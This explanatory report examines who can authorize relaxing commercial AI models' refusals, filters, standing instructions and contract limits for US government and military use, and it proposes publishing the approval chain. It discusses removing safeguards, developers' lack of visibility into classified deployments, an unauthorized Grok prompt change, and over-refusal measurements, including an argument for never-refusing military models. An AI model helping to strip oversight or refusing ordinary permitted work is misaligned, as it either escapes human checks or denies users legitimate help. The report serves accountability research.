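# Disclosing who can authorize relaxed AI behavior in government deployments

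## What it means to relax an AI model for a government

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and plans in reply to written requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop them and sell them with limits on their use. A model declines some requests outright, software around it blocks others, and the customer agrees not to use it for certain purposes. Governments buy these models for office work, intelligence analysis and military planning, and some of the limits interfere with this work. Developers therefore loosen those limits for some government customers.

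A *relaxation* is a change that lets a model do something for a government customer that its training, filters or terms of use would otherwise rule out. Some relaxations are public knowledge. Anthropic stated in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a US federal court, that it does not hold the military to the same restrictions as civilian customers. It added that Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, is less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Outsiders know much less about which officials may ask for a relaxation, whether the developer may refuse, and whether any legislator is told. People disagree about whether this information should be public, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what can be changed in a model and who can change it.

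### The layers that fix a model's behavior

A deployed model's *settings* are everything that determines how it behaves. They fall into four layers, and relaxing one does not require changing the others.

The deepest way to relax a model is through training. A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good and bad answers. The model learns which requests to refuse mostly in the second stage. Changing those refusals means changing the model itself, which requires having a copy of it. Normally only the developer can do this for Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, but any agency or contractor with the skill can also do it for an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download.

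Developers publish *model specifications*, which describe how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents are of limited help in understanding government versions. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is for its general-access models and that some specialized models "don't fully fit this constitution". The magazine Reason has pointed out that the modified constitutions of the government models remain undisclosed. Anthropic does say in its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", but only people working in classified environments can use them, so almost no one else can test them. Even a public model's answers are ambiguous evidence. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach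 to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully match the specification, which it usually writes to run up to three months ahead of them. A surprising answer could therefore reflect either a deliberate change or an ordinary failure of training.

*Standing instructions* are text that the model receives before a user types anything, setting out its role and what it should avoid. Whoever builds the application writes them. For a government system, that may be a contractor or the agency's own staff, and they can change the text in minutes. However, OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, from defaults, which they can. (It calls the ranking of instructions behind this distinction the "Chain of Command", which is not a military term here.) An agency could therefore change a default itself but would have to ask the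 developer to change a hard rule. Nobody outside the agency would see a change to a default, and the people using the system might not either.

The *safety stack* is the set of filters, monitors and access controls that a developer runs around a model, separate from the model's own training. It usually includes classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and flag or stop certain kinds. Developers already adjust this layer for selected customers outside government. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, describes programs through which people doing cybersecurity or life-science work can apply for "adjusted safeguards".

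Who can change the safety stack depends largely on whose computers it runs on. The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, has bought models from several developers, and two of them describe very different levels of control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company runs the stack itself in the cloud, updates the classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Axios's *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it cannot see or technically control its models once the Defense Department has deployed them. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that the company can update the military's Claude only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider, and that it cannot see what users type. Each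 account suited the company that gave it, since OpenAI was defending a new deal to a skeptical public and Anthropic was answering the charge that it might disrupt military operations. But the accounts are compatible because the companies had set up their deployments differently. Under either arrangement, outsiders would not notice that a block had been removed, though a user might.

The outermost layer is written rules. A *usage policy* is the developer's published rules on what customers may use its models for, and a contract can widen or narrow those rules for one customer. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for governments where the contract and the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". In 2024 it described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on weapons design, censorship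 and malicious cyber operations. The Defense Department has since pressed for an *any lawful use* standard, under which the government may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it.

Changing this layer takes signatures but no engineering, and it does not alter the software. A contract can permit a use that the model still refuses, or forbid one that the model would perform. Anthropic made a related point to the court when it argued that its usage policy gives it no special capability to control or oversee government operations. Anyone can compare this month's usage policy with last month's, but contracts may not be public. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on documents that the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, including OpenAI's February agreement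 for classified networks. The government had blacked out the entire text of the agreement's section on models for national security.

### Why governments ask for relaxations

The most obvious reason to relax a model for a government is that models built for civilians refuse military work. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize drone strikes against enemy combatants, it refused. Officials also give an administrative reason. One told Axios, for its *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that negotiating individual uses with a vendor is unworkable. A Defense Department policy from January 2026, quoted in Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

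In 2026, two research teams published measurements of how often models refuse legitimate military questions. The highest refusal rate one team found was more than fifty times the other's.

For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without AI help. Each query had to be realistic, common and something a model might consider unsafe. The team put the queries to 31 public models and sorted the replies into answers, refusals on grounds of safety or policy, deflections into generalities, admissions of not knowing, and blanks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of the queries and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most (66.7%) and GPT 5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% and returned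 blanks for another 12.8%, which the team thought filters outside the model probably caused.

The same team works for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. EdgeRunner had tuned an open OpenAI model for military tasks. The tuned version still refused 96.7% of the queries, compared with 97.0% for the original, so teaching a model about military work evidently does not relax it.

These figures surely overstate how often models would refuse a soldier on an ordinary day, because the veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result, and its researchers argue for military models that never refuse. The evidence is weaker still because another language model sorted the replies. Three such models agreed at least 98.6% of the time, but the team had not yet compared their labels with human ones.

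In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from doctrine instead, turning passages from US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions. They put these to 21 models. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what constrains the attack. The model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, declined nine questions, or 1.7%, and most models declined none. The few refusals tended to involve weighty matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some of them.

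DeepSeek R1, which was included in both tests, had the lowest refusal rate of the 31 public models on the veterans' queries (25.8%) but the second highest of the 21 models on the doctrine questions (1.3%). Most of the gap between the studies probably comes from the questions themselves. The doctrine questions were like an exam in which models chose the right rule from three options, and Johns and colleagues had screened them by hand to avoid violent content. FitzGerald and colleagues instead sought out queries likely to trigger refusals. The higher refusal rates from the veterans' queries are likely a better guide to how often a civilian model would refuse a unit's most sensitive work. Neither team tested Claude Gov or OpenAI's models for classified networks, so the results help explain why agencies ask for relaxations but don't show how far developers have gone in granting them.

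Some refusals, however, protect the military itself. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, grants that a safeguard meant to discourage users from killing people does not suit an organization whose missions require killing. But she worries about removing the other safeguards without replacing them. A disgruntled service member might ask a model for a plan to evade security and sell classified data. A foreign hacker with a legitimate user's stolen credentials could tamper with the system from within. She also imagines that long conversations with chatbots could persuade someone standing watch over nuclear weapons that the world is a simulation. She wants the Defense Department and the developers to decide together which queries a military model should block, redirect, or report at once to a commander.

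Most of Eoyang's cases are hypothetical. Still, a model that refused nothing would help the insider as readily as the analyst, which is a reason not to treat refusals as a single number to minimize. The Defense Department once proposed buying OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", though both parties told The Intercept that the phrase came from a draft and was later dropped. Eoyang thinks someone has to review the refusals and decide which to lift, for which users, and what should replace them.

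### The approval chain

The *approval chain* is the set of offices that take part in such a decision. Its five steps are to request, approve, carry out, notify and review.

A unit or program office requests the change and explains what it needs the model to do. Someone with authority then approves or rejects it. That could be a commander, a senior civilian official, the developer, or several of them jointly. If the developer can block a relaxation the government wants, by contract or by technical control, it has a *developer veto*. The approval may be permanent, or it may be a *waiver*, which allows an exception to a rule in a given case while the rule stays in force.

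Who carries out the change depends on the layer. A new version of a closed model has to come from its developer, while an agency's contractor can rewrite standing instructions within hours. Notifying means telling people who had no part in the decision, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee. *Legislative notice* is a duty to tell legislators, in public or in confidence. Finally, someone reviews what the unit did with the relaxation and whether it should continue.

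One office may handle several steps, and some steps may be missing. For example, the approval chain may consist of little more than a colonel who can request a change, approve it and have an aide type it into the standing instructions, with no rule requiring him to tell anyone.

A government can disclose the approval chain without disclosing the settings, for example by printing the chain in a regulation and keeping the settings classified. A published chain might state that an agency's director may approve relaxations, that the developer must agree, and that two committees are notified of each one within 30 days. An adversary could not learn from this what any model will now do, but could learn it from published settings, including which kinds of question a filter no longer stops. Some chains would still reveal something sensitive. If a chain included a special office for relaxations in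 targeting, it would reveal that somebody expects to need them.

Developers currently publish much more about a model's settings than about the chain of people who can authorize changes to them. Anthropic, for example, publishes long lists of prohibitions, but its clause on tailoring them for governments identifies only Anthropic as a party to the decision. The clause does not specify who in the company decides, who in the government may ask, or whom either must tell.

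### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence unit runs a commercial model on a classified network. An analyst gives it reports on 40 named people, all foreign nationals living abroad, and asks it to rank the people by the threat they pose. The model refuses. The unit's lawyers consider the ranking lawful, and its analysts already draw up such lists by hand, so the unit asks for permission to lift the limit.

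Any layer could be blocking the request. The developer may have trained the model to decline it, or a filter may have caught it. A cautious contractor may have added a line against assessing individuals to the standing instructions, in which case someone in the building might be able to change it. The terms of use may also prohibit the request. Anthropic's terms, for example, prohibit tracking people without their consent and scoring their trustworthiness without their knowledge or agreement, unless a government's contract provides otherwise.

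The relaxation would save the analysts days of work and might bring a dangerous person to their attention sooner. It could also put a harmless man at the top of a list that other officials use to choose whom to watch, detain or strike. If the government published its approval chain, an outsider could find out which official has to sign such a request and whether the developer can block it, but not that this unit had made one. If it published the settings, anyone, including the 40 people on the list, could learn that the model now ranks people by threat.

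## What is known about who can change government AI settings

No complete approval chain is public for any of the main US government deployments of commercial models. The evidence comes from company announcements, contract papers released because of a lawsuit, and press reports based on unnamed sources. Most of it concerns whether the developer can refuse a request to relax a model's behavior, because Anthropic and the Defense Department publicly disputed this in early 2026. The known terms rarely identify an official who may request relaxed behavior, and none requires anyone to tell legislators.

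The military arrangements grew out of four agreements made in July 2025, when the Defense Department hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes for up to $200 million each. In 2026 the department negotiated amendments to put the companies' models on classified networks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other federal agencies use, wrote its own contract clause for AI. The table shows what is publicly known about the approval chain for each arrangement.

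| Arrangement | Who may ask | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? | Who hears of it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tailored terms for governments (since 2024) | "Certain governmental customers"; no office specified | Anthropic, when it agrees to a contract | Yes, before signing; afterwards it depends on the contract | Unknown | Published by the developer |
| OpenAI on classified networks (February and March 2026) | Unknown | OpenAI for the safety stack; both parties for contract terms | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unknown | Published by the developer; some contract pages released by court action, with the oversight section blacked out |
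| Google on classified networks (April 2026) | The government; no office specified | Apparently the government | Apparently not, for filters and safety settings | Unknown | Reported from unnamed sources |
| xAI on classified networks (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Earlier prototype papers released by court action; classified terms unknown |
| GSA clause (drafts of March and June, final text of October 2026) | The agency, through a feedback channel (March draft) | Unspecified in the March draft | Not on grounds of company policy in the March draft; GSA dropped that rule in June | The government, within seven days of the contractor identifying a change that weakens guardrails | Published by the government |

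### Anthropic's tailored terms

Under Anthropic's published rule on tailoring its limits for governments, the company judges whether the contract and the safeguards are adequate. It also ties the tailored restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", so an agency that lacks legal authority for some use should not get the limit lifted. Anthropic can still turn down an agency whose authority is clear.

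Because the rule works through contracts, a request to change the terms must go through someone who can sign for the agency. A commander who wants to get past a refusal would have to go to the contracting staff, unless the existing contract already permits the use and only a filter or standing instruction blocks it.

The exceptions that Anthropic announced in 2024 give some idea of how it first used this discretion. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis for purposes such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. They covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 in the company's own scheme for matching safeguards to the dangers of a model's abilities. An agency that wanted the same exception for a higher-level model would have needed a new decision from Anthropic. The company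 promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly, but it did not promise to publish the results, and it did not identify the agencies.

The intelligence unit in the invented case might have qualified under these terms, since its work is foreign intelligence analysis and its lawyers consider that work lawful. But none of Anthropic's examples involves ranking named people by threat, so someone would have had to decide whether the exception covered this use. The announcement does not specify whether the agency or Anthropic would make that decision.

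Anthropic has the most power to refuse before it signs a contract. For ordinary customers, a safeguards team monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off an account. But Anthropic told the appeals court that it cannot see what users do on classified networks. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. A developer that cannot see how its tools are used can hardly check whether a unit has stayed within the limits of a relaxation the developer agreed to.

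In early 2026, Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up agreement for classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in March by designating the company a supply-chain risk and banning its services from government use. A federal judge later overturned the decision. Anthropic could therefore refuse new terms, but refusing put its other government business at risk.

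### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and described it publicly the next day. By its own account, it has the strongest position of the four developers. OpenAI said it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where someone might connect them to a weapon. If this is accurate, an officer who wants a filter lifted needs OpenAI's agreement.

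The phrase "full discretion" comes from OpenAI's description of the deal, however, and does not appear in the contract language the company quoted. That language permits "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The protocols, or some unpublished section, may give OpenAI that discretion. The company has not said who on its staff would decide on a request, or what would happen if a commander and OpenAI disagreed about a filter. It did say it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. That would be a remedy for a serious breach, but of little use in a dispute over a single setting, which could arise without either side breaking the terms.

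OpenAI also claimed that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This would be important evidence about relaxations elsewhere, but OpenAI named no laboratory and gave no support for the claim. It made the claim while explaining why it had accepted a deal after a competitor's negotiations collapsed.

Some of the limits in the quoted contract language depend on rules that the Defense Department can change. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department changed its policy to stop requiring human control in some situation, the contractual limit might disappear there too, without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes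 would not loosen it. The quoted language partly supports this, since it cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but it also refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date. Whether the department can loosen this limit alone or needs OpenAI's agreement depends on how a court or the two parties would read those phrases.

A few days after the signing, the public got an unusually clear view of how the terms can change. Critics had said the agreement seemed to allow mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, to rework it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. By Monday, March 2, they had new language prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data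 bought from brokers. The earlier text had mentioned only "private information", which might have allowed the use of purchased location records and browsing histories. Axios reported that evening that nobody had formally signed the change.

This amendment tightened the limits, but it shows that a chief executive and an under secretary could agree on new terms within days. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Axios report mentions a role for legislators or an outside reviewer. The same two offices could presumably loosen the terms just as quickly, and critics could not have objected if the company had kept the agreement secret.

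OpenAI also said in the March announcement that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, and that serving them "would require a new agreement". Altman described the requirement on X as "a follow-on modification" to the contract. OpenAI would have to sign either one, so it could refuse in both cases. But outsiders would be more likely to notice a new agreement, because a company might well announce it. The public learned the details of an earlier modification to OpenAI's contract only because a news site sued for them.

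The department also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI called it a forum for "ongoing dialogue" and did not say the group could approve or reject changes.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept brought its lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' agreements, many heavily blacked out. The pages included an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labeled P00003. The company's deliverables included testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The contract defined these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", but did not specify which kinds of request they should stop refusing. The wording fit the department's January 2026 policy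 of seeking models free from vendors' limits on lawful military use.

A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The dispute is over whether The Intercept received the same text that OpenAI accepted.

The Intercept had asked the government for only final, executed contracts and no drafts. None of the released documents was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. The Intercept also contacted OpenAI for comment. Hours later, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Defense Department needed more time to look into the matter.

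OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the department had proposed it in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the signed contract. He promised a full explanation of how the document had passed through the department's checks, then stopped responding. Days later the government's lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Another Defense Department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

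OpenAI denied ever having agreed to the language, but the department's statement covers only active contracts. It would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks in February and the parties had then replaced it. Still, a mistaken release is quite plausible. Staff who process hundreds of pages for a lawsuit could easily pick up the wrong version, and a lawyer who relied on them would repeat the mistake. The signed page of February 6 does not settle whether the parties ever agreed to the phrase, because both say that the version they executed had different wording. The department could settle this by releasing the final P00003.

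The later agreement, of February 27, has a blacked-out section on national security models with the same heading about refining "Mission Models". The heading indicates that the parties still had some arrangement for these models, but not whether it concerned refusals.

Even as a draft, the document shows one way the department hoped to get limits relaxed. It tried to order a more compliant model in advance so that nobody would need to ask for each limit to be lifted. There may then be no requests and approvals for particular uses, because the officials who sign the contract approve them all at once. A rule requiring agencies to publish who can grant individual waivers would miss such a purchase unless it also covered contracts.

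According to the rest of the released papers, the four 2025 agreements set up information exchanges with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The department could give the companies test questions from its own work, and the contracts mentioned "iterative refinement" of the models for areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. These arrangements would give officials a natural way to show a developer which refusals were getting in their way, although The Intercept does not report any text giving the AI office authority to approve a relaxation.

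OpenAI's February 27 amendment also provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. An engineer might therefore sit near the people who want a setting changed. It would be useful to know whether the engineer could make the change at a commander's request or would first need permission from OpenAI's headquarters. The amendment's section on "System Oversight" might cover this, but the government blacked out all of it.

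### Google and xAI

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The terms reported by the news site The Information, and summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, put Google in a much weaker position than the one OpenAI claims. Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract has language against using the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but it gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making".

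The language about vetoes alone would leave some doubt about whether Google could refuse to loosen a filter, because Google could argue that this is a change to its product rather than an operational decision like choosing a target. The reported duty to help with filters makes that argument much harder to sustain. But the press accounts paraphrase this duty without quoting it, so the contract could conceivably allow Google to decline requests that are unsafe or technically unreasonable, or specify which officials may make them.

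There is also less evidence than the number of articles might suggest. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, an unnamed source confirms the "all lawful use" standard, but Axios attributes the term on safety settings to The Information, so that term rests on one outlet's reporting. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language". This fits the reported terms, though Axios does not say whether Turner had read the contract. A Google spokesperson reaffirmed the company's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and to autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". This is close to the reported contract language, which somewhat supports that part of the report.

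Google can still decide which projects to join. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Defense Department contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. More than 600 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the classified agreement too, but the company went ahead. If the reported terms are right, that was the company's best opportunity to refuse. In the invented case, the unit could ask Google to adjust a filter that blocked the ranking, and Google would have to help if the ranking was lawful. The government would probably decide whether it was.

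Much less is publicly known about xAI. It signed one of the 2025 prototype agreements and later agreed to put its models on classified networks. It did not comment when The Intercept asked about its contract. The Intercept found no section like OpenAI's "System Oversight" in the papers released on xAI or Google. This is weak evidence that no such section exists, because the news site was still waiting for both companies' classified-network contracts, and the papers it had may date from before anyone had negotiated one. There is therefore no good evidence on who may ask xAI to relax its models' behavior or whether the company can refuse.

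### The General Services Administration clause

GSA drafted its clause largely in public, so readers can trace how the rules on refusals changed between March and October 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have nearly abolished the developer veto in contracts that included it. It gave the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". It also took precedence over a company's own terms where the two conflicted.

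The draft's ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training sets. The draft would have overridden usage policies, and it would probably have obliged companies to remove filters and standing instructions that only enforced those policies. Refusals that a developer had trained into the model could have stayed, even though many of these also come from company policy. A contractor's model could therefore have violated the ban without the contractor having any duty to change its weights, the only way to fix the violation.

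The March draft also required contractors to provide formal channels through which the government could "request system modifications or enhancements". It did not specify which officials could use the channels or who had to approve a request that would weaken a safeguard.

Other provisions would have made relaxations hard for outsiders to discover. The draft counted any modification, configuration or fine-tuning done specifically for the government as a "Custom Development", which the contractor had to treat as the government's confidential information. Standing instructions counted as government data. A developer would therefore probably have needed an agency's permission to tell the public how it had relaxed a model for that agency. The government also could not disclose a contractor's confidential documents without a specific legal requirement.

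When negotiating a particular order, the agency and the contractor could have agreed to change several parts of the clause. For example, they could have lifted the ban on refusals or excused the contractor from giving notice of changes.

Contractors objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA published a very different one in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the two for the law firm Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA removed the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on policy-based refusals. Under the June draft, the government could use a system only for the work defined in the contract or order, and only with the features the company sold commercially. An agency that wanted a specially relaxed model would presumably have to negotiate for one, and the company could refuse.

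The June draft also removed the parties' freedom to revise the clause for a single order. Pullin and colleagues explain that any adjustment would need written authorization from the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages a contract for the government. No known arrangement comes closer to identifying who can grant a waiver. But the waiver would apply to GSA's contract rules, and a contracting officer could authorize it without knowing much about what the model would then do. Nothing in the lawyers' comparison suggests that a technical or legal reviewer had to agree.

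GSA issued the final text at the end of September. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), published by the news site FedScoop, contracting officers could use it immediately, would have to use it from October 19, and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that remains in effect as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause still takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). That matters less than in March, when the clause itself prohibited refusals based on company policy.

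Agencies kept some leverage over developers. The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause also asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that this language left an agency or official "a little bit of room" to "force the hand of a vendor", though he thought the final version was much less open to political misuse than the earlier ones. An official who wanted a model to answer differently could present the request as a call for greater objectivity and mention that the agency might otherwise stop using the product. The company could refuse, but it would have a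 strong commercial reason to comply.

Every version of the clause required contractors to tell the government about certain changes to a model. In March, this duty covered any change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use, and any change that increased bias or made outputs less truthful. The contractor had to report a change within seven days of identifying it. The report had to describe the change and its purpose, explain how the contractor had evaluated the effects, and list any new limitations or possible harms. The seven-day limit remained in October. Will reports that the final clause applies it to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or constraints, or makes the model perform worse.

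This is the most specific notice rule in the known arrangements, but it is meant to protect the customer. It helps an agency whose supplier has quietly altered a model its staff depend on. If the agency asked for the guardrail to be weakened, it would already know most of what was in the notice. The notice might still reach a different office, since a program manager could have made the request without telling the contracting officer. The agency would also have a written description of the change, which an inspector general could later ask to see.

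The March draft does not require anyone to tell the public or Congress about any change. Will's account of the October clause describes notice only to the government. The final clause may make voluntary disclosure harder. It defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the AI and that shows how the government works, or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July for deciding which government data to protect. A developer's record that an agency had asked it to lift a filter on targeting questions would seem to meet this definition. In that case, the developer could not freely publish even counts of such requests by agency if they gave clues to what each agency was doing.

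The clause also applies only to contracts that GSA administers, so it does not cover the prototype agreements that the Defense Department signed directly with the four developers. The March draft required only the contractor to give notice of changes. Under that draft, an agency employee who rewrote a model's standing instructions would not have had to tell anyone, even if the rewrite removed a safeguard whose removal the contractor would have had to report.

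## The case for publishing the approval chain

Under this proposal, governments would publish the approval chain and keep the settings secret where necessary. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for relaxations of AI models, but people working on related problems, such as preventing coups and reassuring rival states, have suggested many of the components, which fit into a notice of about a page.

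### A draft notice

The draft below is for an imaginary intelligence agency that uses commercial models. The job titles and time limits are only examples. The last column shows what a hostile reader could learn about the agency's operations from each line.

| Subject | Draft text | What it reveals about operations |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This notice covers every relaxation of a commercial AI model that the agency uses, whether through training, filters, standing instructions or contract terms. | Nothing, if the public already knows that the agency uses such models |
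| Request | The head of a division may request a relaxation, in writing and with reasons. | Nothing |
| Approval | The deputy director approves or rejects the request after advice from the general counsel. Nobody may approve their own request. | Nothing |
| Carrying out | The developer changes the model and its filters. The chief AI officer changes standing instructions. | A little: an intruder learns whose account to steal |
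| Fixed limits | Nobody may approve a relaxation that would let a model help overthrow the constitutional government, or alter or hide the record of relaxations. | Nothing |
| Developer's right to refuse | The developer may refuse to change its model or filters. It gives its reasons within ten working days. | Nothing |
| Notification | Within 30 days of each approval, the agency notifies its inspector general and two named legislative committees in confidence. | Nothing |
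| Duration | A relaxation ends after 180 days unless the deputy director renews it. | Nothing |
| Emergencies | When delay would endanger life, the senior duty officer may approve a relaxation for 72 hours and must notify the inspector general within that time. | A little: an adversary learns that a faster route with fewer signatures exists |
| Yearly counts | Each January the agency publishes how many relaxations its staff requested, how many it approved, how many it and the developer refused, how many were emergencies, and how many remain in force. | Possibly something: a sharp rise could point to a new campaign |
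| Changes | The agency publishes any change to this notice 30 days before the change takes effect. | Nothing |

Eight of the eleven lines reveal nothing about any operation, because they would be the same however many limits the agency relaxed that year. The agency could reduce the risk from the other three by, for example, publishing its counts as ranges or leaving out who edits the standing instructions.

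The draft has at least one gap. It gives the developer ten working days, but a 72-hour emergency would end before then, so a real notice would also have to specify who answers for the developer at night.

The scope is broad because a notice limited to individual waivers would miss a more compliant model ordered in advance, like the one the Defense Department once proposed to buy from OpenAI. The scope also has to include standing instructions, which an agency can rewrite without involving the developer. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organization GovAI, gives an example of how much these instructions matter. In July 2025, an unauthorized change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework described no measures to prevent such changes.

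The agency is best placed to publish the approval chain, since it knows about changes that the developer never sees. Chan similarly suggests that organizations that adapt a model for their own use could publish their own model specifications, which might be more useful to the public than the original developer's. A developer could add a shorter notice identifying the executives who may agree to a relaxation. The developer might not be allowed to publish counts, because the GSA clause could cover them as information about how the government works.

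The draft gives the developer a veto, but the approval chain could be published with or without one. Under terms like those reported for Google, the line about the developer would read "The developer may not refuse a lawful request." People who disagree about whether the developer should have a veto could still support publishing whichever version is true.

The nearest model for the yearly counts is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a set of company rules proposed by a researcher who left Google DeepMind. It would have seven senior employees review government contracts against two standards, one on human control over the use of force and the other on untargeted profiling. The reviewers could find that a contract broke a standard but could not block it. Only the company's chief scientist or chief executive could override that finding, and either would have to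 explain the decision in writing within 30 days. A yearly report would give the number of overrides and the level at which each decision was made. The reviewers would count each agency and end user separately, so that one large contract could not hide several deployments.

The draft's 30-day notice of changes also comes from these rules, which would require such notice before the company's leaders could weaken or dissolve the review body. However, the yearly reports would go to the company's AI employees, not the public. The rules also do not identify who may approve an ordinary relaxation. Changes to refusals and filters would go through "the normal review process", and the named executives would decide only when the reviewers find a breach.

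In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to set up a framework for examining new models before their release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) asks for similar public figures on this largely secret process, with yearly statistics on how many models the group reviews, how long the reviews take and what the group decides. She would classify "specific technical findings, not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". The draft notice separates secret from public information in much the same way, although De Mooy is writing about permission to release a model, not permission to relax its behavior.

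De Mooy also wants a consequence when officials fail to report, such as a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress. The draft has none, so an agency could stop publishing without consequence. Legislation could add one. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A law on approval chains would have to bind officials as well as contractors.

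### An office to hold responsible
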